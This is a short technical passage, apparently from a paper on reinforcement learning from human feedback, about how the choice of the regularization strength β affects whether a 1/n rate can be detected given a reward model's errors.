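The choice of β also matters because the 1/n rate requires reward errors below about β. At β = 0.1, that is only 4% of the 2.4 gap between the best model and the supervised baseline, and a reward model trained on 77,000 comparisons may not be that accurate on the responses its policy favors. The same test at β = 1 would allow errors ten times as large, so it would be more likely to detect the 1/n rate if it exists.
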